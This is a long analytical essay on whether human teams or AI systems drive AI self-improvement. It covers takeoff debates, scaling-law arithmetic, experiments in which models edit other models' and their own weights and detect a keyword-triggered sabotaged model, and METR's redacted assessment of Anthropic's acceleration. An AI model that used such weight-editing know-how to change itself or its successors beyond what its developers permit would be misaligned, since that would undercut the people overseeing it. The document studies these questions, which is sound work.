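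They disagreed mainly about whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else, which is not Legg's question. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements made in many places, which firms would buy, sell and copy. Most of the improvement may then come from neither the team nor its machine, a third possibility beyond Legg's two. If useful outside work adds the equivalent of another 100,000 researchers to the laboratory in the table, then 100,000 copies of the AI supply slightly less than half of the total effort. Secrecy among AI companies would reduce the outside contribution, but they still buy their chips from other firms.

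Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that culture and the computer industry were already improving themselves. Chan and colleagues accept that older technologies have had similar feedback loops, since better chips help engineers design better chips. They argue that AI may differ in how much it contributes to its successors as it takes over a growing share of the tasks. On this view, Engelbart's tools and a self-improving AI differ only in degree, and there could be many stages between them.

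Christiano's essay gives a general reason to expect those stages. When many people are trying to build something valuable, a slightly worse version is usually easier to build and still worth having, so somebody builds it first. An AI that makes AI research slightly faster should therefore come before one that makes it significantly faster, which should come before one that makes it radically faster. People would do most of the work in the early stages, and the AI's share would grow.

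Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff," which he defined as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

His argument could fail if research ability has a threshold, below which a system finds a few improvements and gets stuck, and above which it keeps going. Hall took this possibility seriously, noting that Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans but that their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would keep improving itself.

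People usually make comparisons of this kind with chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they are more likely to notice and exploit a weak version of research ability. This makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Even if Christiano is right, his argument does not establish where human level falls in the sequence. The period of mediocre research assistance could come before an AI can match people at most other things. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why companies may automate AI research before most other work. AI research takes place largely on computers and often has clear measures of success. The companies also have unmatched expertise in their own work, data about it, and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

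Hall's forecast of secretaries and truck drivers has aged badly in this respect. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But research ability is uneven too. Chan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. So an AI can be a very productive programmer and still depend on people at certain points in a project.

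Gradual progress thus supports the idea that people would lead the work at first, but it may count against Legg's timing. He wrote about what would happen "once we have a human level AGI", and if abilities arrive unevenly, AI could have taken over much of the work from people by then.

### How Kruel's other respondents answered

Kruel's interviews ran from 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Some respondents answered his original question about how fast a machine could modify itself to vastly superhuman ability, and others answered a reworded version.

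The answers covered almost the whole scale. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave a 5 per cent chance of reaching superhuman intelligence within hours, 50 per cent within days and 90 per cent within five years. He measured superhuman intelligence by how many human jobs a machine could do, so he may have set a lower bar than Kruel did. Loosemore thought the change was nearly certain unless people built the AI with poor techniques. Hector Levesque, who worked on how machines represent knowledge, thought the chances were good because a human-level machine should be able to learn what people know faster than they do.

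Monica Anderson, who ran an AI company, answered 0.00 per cent. Peter Bentley of University College London said it would not happen and called the question "rather silly". Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general-purpose AI, thought such scenarios rested on wrong or unsupported assumptions.

Some of the more useful answers gave conditions instead of a number. Hall said everything depended on the price of computation when the process began. In 1970, all the world's computers might barely have been enough to run one human-equivalent program, and that program would have been far from able to improve itself to superhuman level. By 2050, he thought, the task would probably be trivial. If he was right, the later human-level AI arrives, the shorter the period in which people do most of the work, because cheaper computation makes it easier to run copies of the AI.

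Kevin Korb, a machine learning researcher, thought the answer depended on how people had built the AI. If they had copied a brain from an extremely detailed recording, he put the probability at about zero. If they had reached human level through advances in design, he expected a "Singularity" to follow, but he thought it was hard to guess how fast such machines would improve themselves.

Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of general AI, gave the answer closest to Legg's. Like Legg, he was asked what the machine would do and answered in terms of what people could do with it. He suggested asking how long it would take "us" to make a computer copy of a human brain vastly better. He expected "relatively slow progress" that might speed up later, and he thought that if there were an easy way to improve the software, natural selection would probably have found it.

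These answers don't show how common Legg's view was, because Kruel wrote to researchers he considered prominent and to people others had suggested, and he never asked who would do the scaling. They show only that not everyone who expected rapid improvement expected the machine to start it. Loosemore was among the most confident of these respondents, and he described people turning up the clock speed as the first step.

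### How long the team's lead could last

The objections are stronger together than separately. The ability to copy the AI matters little if the copies are too expensive to run, or if they are cheap but the team gives them no chips. An AI that excels at research would still add only one worker if the company could afford to run only one copy.

The laboratory in the earlier example can run 200 copies of its first human-level system alongside 1,000 people. If the price of running a copy falls 9-fold a year and the budget stays the same, the copies will outnumber the people after about nine months. If the price falls 900-fold a year, this will take about three months. If each copy is only a tenth as productive as a researcher, the laboratory will need 10,000 copies to match its staff, which will take about 21 months at the slower rate and seven at the faster one. These periods could be longer,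 because prices might fall more slowly for the most capable systems than they have for older levels of performance.

Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On these figures, the AI would overtake the people in amount of work well before the end of that interval, even though the calculation began with an unusually expensive system. Cheap copies and a willingness to delegate would shorten the team's stage considerably, but that stage would still come first, as in Legg's order. The team's people would have done most of the early work, made the system cheap enough to copy and decided to give the copies chips.

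Legg's claim could be wrong about who does the work after human level if AI abilities develop unevenly. If an AI became an excellent and inexpensive researcher before it matched people at other kinds of work, the team might never do more of the work than the AI after human level. People would still have led at an earlier stage, as both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected, and they might still control the chips.

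## Who understands the system well enough to improve it

Legg expected the team to go first because it consists of the people "who understand how it works". In 2011 he could have been picturing a program whose designers knew what every part was for. Because training sets the weights of a neural network, its designers can know a lot about making the system and little about the result. At least three kinds of understanding are involved:

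- Knowing the recipe means being able to make the system again, with the same code, data, settings and training stages.
- Predicting performance means being able to estimate how good a larger system will be before paying to train it.
- Knowing the insides means being able to say which computations in the finished network produce its answers.

AI developers have scaled their systems much as brewers made beer in ever larger vats for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. The brewers had a recipe and could roughly predict how a batch would turn out.

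### Predicting a larger model with a formula

Researchers use loss to measure how well a language model predicts text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted one formula to the results:

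loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can guess every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited text. The constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs, without any theory of what the networks compute.

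The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for Chinchilla and for a model ten times as large with ten times as much text:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
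|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs 100 times the compute. This increase halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14 to 16 per cent. Another hundredfold increase in compute would only lower the loss to 1.75.

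These are steeply diminishing returns, but a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute, and its predicted loss was 0.06 lower. It still scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects.

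Gopher's builders knew how to train a very large model, but they relied on a poor prediction of how to divide compute between model size and training text. An earlier study had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow about equally. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

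*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the original data and found that the formula's published constants do not fit it adequately, so 1.94 and 1.81 are illustrations rather than reliable estimates. The advice about proportions depends less on the exact constants, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget as long as a and b are about equal (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025).

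Extrapolation is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, using up to 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were poor, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. A cautious team could scale in smaller steps and refit the formula after each one.

Legg and his co-authors call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but Genewein and colleagues also note cases where simple scaling laws break down. Even a team that could forecast loss perfectly would not know whether a model with a loss of 1.81 could invent a better training method. A team aiming for a significantly superhuman system would have to train it to learn what it could do.

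It could do that without being able to explain the system. Scaling requires the training recipe. Good predictions make scaling cheaper and less risky, but the formula behind them doesn't describe what any parameter in the model does.

### What people can explain about the insides

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. It is useful to compare these with a network that people can explain completely. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines one that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air to break bricks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, wrote this network's weights directly, so no training was involved.

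Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Two language models independently translated the weights into Python programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tested.

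Trained networks are much harder to understand. A Breakout network that learned by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, most of them very small. Goworek and colleagues consider the exact functions of individual components in conventionally trained networks "almost impossible to disentangle". A large language model has billions of weights set by training.

Researchers can still recover a lot of partial information. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a model's internal activity into millions of "features", which often correspond to recognisable topics or ideas. J-Lens, a 2026 tool from Anthropic, describes this activity in words and produces more text than the model itself writes. Goworek and colleagues point out that this is far more than anyone can read and suggest having AI agents do the repetitive inspection, which would mean that people learn about one AI's internals partly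 from another AI's reports.

In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* described a comprehensive understanding of the leading models as "a long way off". Meanwhile, developers had been increasing effective compute roughly tenfold a year. If Legg's phrase meant understanding how a system works internally, no team of the kind he described exists for today's largest models.

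### When one model edits another

If AI systems could read weights better than people do, they might have the understanding the team lacks. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the best-known evidence for this on 2 November 2026, under the name "weight-space programming".

They gave Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model made by Alibaba. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Qwen tended to repeat itself on mathematics problems until it ran out of space, and 85 of its first 96 test answers ended that way. Astra could run Python code and test Qwen on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two of Qwen's layers added to its internal activity, and changed those layers' weights to weaken the pattern.

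*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes an edit to 131,072 of Qwen's weights, about 0.016 per cent of the model. After the edit, Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

Most of this gain probably came from removing an obstacle to an ability Qwen already had. The MIT researchers also tried Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, and the best result was a rise from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent, IT之家 reports. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis in which Qwen's gain shrank sharply under different text-generation settings.

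The MIT researchers also had Astra write whole networks, including a Breakout player that scored 517. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated this in a three-day project and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they asked for networks to play Breakout with the board mirrored or upside down. These networks averaged 515, while a network written for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version.

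Astra seems to do this by working out a strategy as a program and then translating it into weights. Nobody has a short list of rules for recognising handwritten digits, and on that task its networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82 per cent, and ordinary training scored about 97 per cent.

Writing a neural network's weights directly is difficult, even when the rules of the task are known. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games. The strongest models wrote Python programs that solved 97 to 100 per cent of the test episodes, but the best networks of a fixed design solved only 56 per cent. An AI trying to improve its successor would currently do better to write training code than to write the weights directly.

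AI models' reading of neural network weights has turned out to be shallower than it first appeared. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole and showed Astra only its weights. Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it misread the action that hits a mole. A person could have seen most of what it recovered in a simple heatmap of the first layer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different model, describing that model's reading as local arithmetic combined with prior knowledge. It also warns that a model may find a successful edit by search, without understanding the network.

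A harder test used small language models, some of which the researchers had trained to produce gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra had to pick the sabotaged model from a pair by reading the weights, without running any code. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when the researchers had sabotaged the model throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had done so only afterwards, though the second result could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the sabotage did.

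### A model working on its own weights

Astra edited models thousands of times smaller than itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the old idea of a seed AI by giving a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights.

The model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write Python code to read and change its weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times. It could also look up its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to reason out every change.

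In one session, about 80 per cent of the model's practice answers hit a short length limit before they were finished, but 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. The model compared its hidden states from finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference in its late layers, but this made its answers worse. After several more failures it tried an early layer, where removing 5 per cent of the difference helped. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the practice problems, but by only 1.1 points on new problems with a limit four times as long.

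The researchers then ran eight sessions with an extra check before the model submitted an edit. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions. Two of the other three produced clear improvements of 4.0 and 6.6 points on new problems. The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to one type of setting in many of the model's layers.

The experiment demonstrated self-improvement but no recursive loop, because every session started from the original weights and the improved model never did the editing. The results also depended heavily on model size. A 2-billion-parameter version of the model made no edits, while the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve problems.

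In a separate task, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model so badly that it solved nothing, then asked the undamaged original to repair it. The original first treated the earliest layers as the likely source of the fault. It then measured the weights across many layers and found the faulty matrix (a table of weights), which contained a value 1,397 times the typical size. Its repair raised the copy's accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent before the damage. The copy would have reached 55 per cent if the original had changed only that matrix, but it also altered 19 healthy ones.

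Edits like these may not need a language model. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes a fixed procedure that measures a network, picks a type of edit, tests it and undoes it if it does not help. When tested on choosing the right type of edit, the procedure scored 83.3 per cent, while a 27-billion-parameter language model with the same tools scored 33.3 per cent. A person who understands the mathematics can therefore put much of the required skill into an ordinary program.

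Yao also proved a limit on such edits. Changing one linear layer while leaving the earlier layers alone can only recombine the information that those earlier layers pass on. If they have discarded the colours in a picture, no change to the last layer will let the network sort pictures by colour. To add such an ability, the developer has to change the earlier layers too, usually by training them.

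Goworek and colleagues add that running a leading language model for long enough to write another network's weights might cost more than training that network. They think this weakens the hope that weight editing will lead to recursive self-improvement.

### Access to oneself

After reading the statistics on its graded answers, the 27-billion-parameter model wrote that its "reasoning is sound" but that it did not reach conclusions efficiently. Some of its comments, including this one, sound like introspection, but anyone else could have drawn this conclusion from the same statistics. The model also used a software tool to obtain its hidden states, much as a researcher would.

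In a stronger sense, introspection would mean that a model can report on its internal activity without measuring it from outside. A researcher can test for this by secretly altering a model's hidden states and asking whether it notices anything, because nothing in the text would reveal the change. Fan and colleagues did not test this. A model that could introspect this way reliably would have information about itself that the team could get only by asking, and the team would still need to check its answers against measurements.

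Even without introspection, a model can have far better access to itself than a person has to their own brain. A neuroscientist may know a lot about memory, but she cannot list the strengths of her own synapses or change a thousand of them and see what happens. She has no spare copy of her brain if the change goes wrong. The model in Fan's experiment could save its weights, alter some of them, compare both versions on the same problems, and discard the change.

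Astra could also draw on the scientific literature. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably edit weights only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. In the MIT work, Astra found the parts of a small model that copy earlier text by using a published method that the researchers had not mentioned to it. Unlike the neuroscientist, a model can apply what it has read about neural networks to its own network.

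The comparison with a brain is less useful for deciding whether the team or the machine is better placed to improve the system, because the team can read everything the machine can. Its members can open the same weight files, run the same tests and restore the same backups, so any advantage for the machine has to come from doing more with them. The team can also withhold the machine's access to the files. A model does not see its weights in an ordinary conversation, and the developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private, although anyone can download an openly released model such as Qwen.

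### Predicting which experiments will work

A researcher could do more by predicting the results of AI experiments before running them. Suppose only one idea in 20 works and each takes a day to test. A researcher who tests everything will need 20 days per success on average, while one who can rule out half of the bad ideas in advance will need about 10.5. For experiments on large models, this could save a lot of compute.

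The self-editing experiments are a small test of this skill, and the models did not do very well. Most of the edits that the 27-billion-parameter model tried made it worse. It found a useful one because a short length limit let it test many edits quickly. When Fan and colleagues used the full limit, each test took much longer, so the model ran only a few and withdrew its edit. A full-scale training run is far more expensive than any of these tests, so this kind of trial and error would be hard to afford.

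*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests AI agents on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. The best agents could read small networks and write working ones to control simple systems, but they could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An agent that cannot tell the difference may waste a lot of time on impossible edits.

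These results are about edits to weights. A model might be better at predicting the effects of changes to training code, since people have written far more about those. People are not especially good at forecasting either. Researchers did over 400 training runs to learn how to balance model size against the amount of training data, and the resulting formula still extrapolates poorly. But a developer has records of its own past experiments, including unpublished failures, and these records are probably the best available guide to what will work on its next system.

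### How long the team's advantage lasts

The team therefore starts with an advantage, mostly because it has the training recipe and the experimental records. A new model cannot have learned everything about how it was made from its training data, because developers collect much of that data before training is finished. It will not know why the team rejected a design, or which setting made an earlier run fail, unless someone tells it.

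An AI's developers have a strong reason to give it access to their code and past experiments, because that would make it much more useful for AI research. The AI could then learn in days what people took years to learn, though only the part that somebody wrote down. Hundreds of people may have worked on a large model, so probably no single employee knows everything about how it was built, but one AI system could search all of their notes.

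Scores on PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training for other language models, suggest that a model could have all the team's documents and still, for a while, be worse than the team at improving the system. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), the score rose from 9.9 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for its Opus 4.6, released about six months later. The improvement was fast, but it started from a low base.

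The advantage could also shrink because the team comes to know less. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the accumulation of many small changes. A threefold gain in a year could consist of about 110 changes worth 1 per cent each. If AI systems found most of them, people could confirm that each one lowered the loss without learning why it worked. After a few years, the team might still be able to order a training run 100 times as large and roughly predict the result, but it would have to ask the AI what the training method consisted of.

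## Who improves AI systems now

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work AI has already taken over, because companies keep their training methods private. The most detailed outside look at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with employees. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and internal data on AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked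 for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own records of how good they were.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade, and METR was less sure that the models had improved at the same pace on messier work.

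The company's researchers were doing this mainly with AI assistance. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models improve about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

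The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. An index of this kind also has to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, but difficulty has no natural unit. If the scale spreads the hard tasks further apart, recent models appear to have advanced more, because most of their gains are on hard tasks. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

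The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's estimate was still higher than the factor of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's use of data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

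Those models help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. If a company normally gains 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10, its progress doubles that year but may return to 10 points the next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change. The later internal models make that reading harder to defend but don't rule it out, because a few months of data are weak evidence of a yearly trend.

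METR's estimate could be too high for two other reasons. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, and benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. METR also gave reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Its overall judgement of about 2 relied partly on evidence it could not publish.

### What caused the acceleration

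METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving more quickly than before, although that would be the simplest explanation. More compute was presumably still making the models better, but it was not growing fast enough to account for the change.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that, across the industry, effective compute doubles about 3.5 times a year, with better algorithms supplying 1.6 of those doublings. If a company went from 3.5 doublings a year to 7 while its hardware still supplied 1.9, its algorithms would have to supply 5.1. Doubling the rate of total progress would therefore require algorithmic progress about 3.2 times as fast as before. This calculation assumes that benchmark scores rise in step with effective compute, and Anthropic's own figures may be quite different.

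METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR in an interview that staff used to leave some ideas untested when the coding would have taken a day or two, and that AI now let them try many more. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR also thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

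The finding about training compute does not show how much hiring mattered. It also does not rule out a larger supply of chips for small experiments, which could speed up research without changing the size of the final training runs. So the 80 per cent is an informed guess by people who saw much more of the evidence than the public has.

It is also 80 per cent of the increase, not of all progress, which is why the new AI help comes to only 40 per cent of a doubled pace (0.8 ÷ 2). That share depends a lot on how large the acceleration really was:

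| Present pace (old pace = 1) | Part due to new AI help | Pace without it | New AI help as a share of present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 53% |

Even if AI had caused the whole acceleration, it would account for only half of a doubled pace. If AI had already supplied a tenth of the old pace, its total share would be 55 per cent.

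AI's share of algorithmic progress could be larger than its share of total progress. In the example based on industry figures, total progress rises by 3.5 doublings a year, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that rise, or 2.8 doublings. This is 40 per cent of all 7 doublings but 55 per cent of the 5.1 that come from better algorithms. If those figures roughly described Anthropic, AI would account for more than half of the improvement in its algorithms, but people and chips together would still account for most of the improvement in its models.

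### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This sounds incompatible with METR's finding.

Both statements could be true because they compare different things. METR compared the present pace with the past pace, while Anthropic compared the present pace with what it would be if the company had no AI help. In the middle row of the table, removing the new AI help lowers the pace from 2 to 1.2, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, though counting the older AI help as well would bring that figure closer to 2.

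METR still concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had read a private version of the August report, in which the central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa writes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

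### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Readers can see METR's analysis of benchmarks and its conclusions, but they cannot check how METR got from one to the other.

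Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

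His worry about a roadmap is reasonable, since a description of what makes research faster would be useful to a competitor. But withholding that description also lets the company being assessed decide how much of the assessment outsiders can dispute. Brinsa's main complaint is about timing. If a model is already helping to build its successor, outside oversight would be most useful in the months between an advance inside the company and its public disclosure. The blog thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but wanted Congress to obtain the full report.

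Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

The process also had smaller problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

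However, thezvi says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased the result.

### Code and productivity

The companies' own figures are often more dramatic, but most of them don't measure the pace of progress. The best known is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its main codebase) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In 2026, Alphabet reported that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google.

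AI can write a large share of the code without people writing less. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of this, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times the old total. People at Anthropic probably write less code than they used to, but these two figures alone are not enough to establish that, or to establish who decided what the code should do.

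Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies about a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He presented this as his own opinion, which others at METR disagreed with, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no person besides him had.

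One standard model shows why the answer is much less than 8. It treats research output as a product of coding and other work:

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

Here a is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI helped, and the model assumes this share stays the same. If code increases eightfold and other work does not change, research output rises by a factor of 8^a. That factor is about 2.8 if coding took half of the time, exactly 2 if it took a third, and about 1.5 if it took a fifth.

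In the model, people can use more code in place of other work. If every result instead needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher who had spent half of her time on other things could at most double her output, even if coding became instant. She could never merge 8 times as much code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests either that coding used to take nearly all of researchers' time or that people now use much more code for each result.

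The second explanation seems more likely, and it weakens the case for a large gain. When code takes less effort to write, people can test ideas that were not worth testing before, and many of those will be worse than the ideas they would have tested anyway. Someone replying to Kwa raised a related possibility, that a team might test many more ideas and still find good ones only about as often as before.

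Employees' own estimates of their productivity were higher still. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

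Even if the answers were accurate, the overall pace might only have doubled. Suppose that 55 per cent of the work behind a new model goes 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then goes about twice as fast, compared with about 1.8 times as fast using the earlier figure of 6. A change that feels enormous to employees might barely affect the company's rate of progress, because the slower parts, such as training runs, take up most of the remaining time.

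In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) called a staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

### Who leads the research

Some measures bear more directly on who is in charge. When Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers in August 2025, they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). By September 2026 the company was publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

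People still supervise the work that Anthropic counts as led by Claude, so "leads" means less than it suggests. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading. If those models tend to give Claude too much credit, the 26 per cent figure is too high, although a constant bias would not easily explain the rise from under 1 per cent. The figure cannot be compared directly with the 20 per cent from 2025, because an engineer can delegate a tedious task completely without letting the AI lead any research.

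In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. When OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene more than half of the time.

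That figure probably understates how much the agents depend on people, because it leaves out tasks they failed even with help. It also does not measure how much help they needed. Restarting a crashed program and noticing that the whole experiment is pointless are each one intervention, but the second contributes far more. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Trials of autonomous research

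Controlled trials can show what an AI does without human help. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a trial that used unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. In both case studies, the papers' authors rejected the research that agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had produced. A repeat of one study with an OpenAI model gave a similar result.

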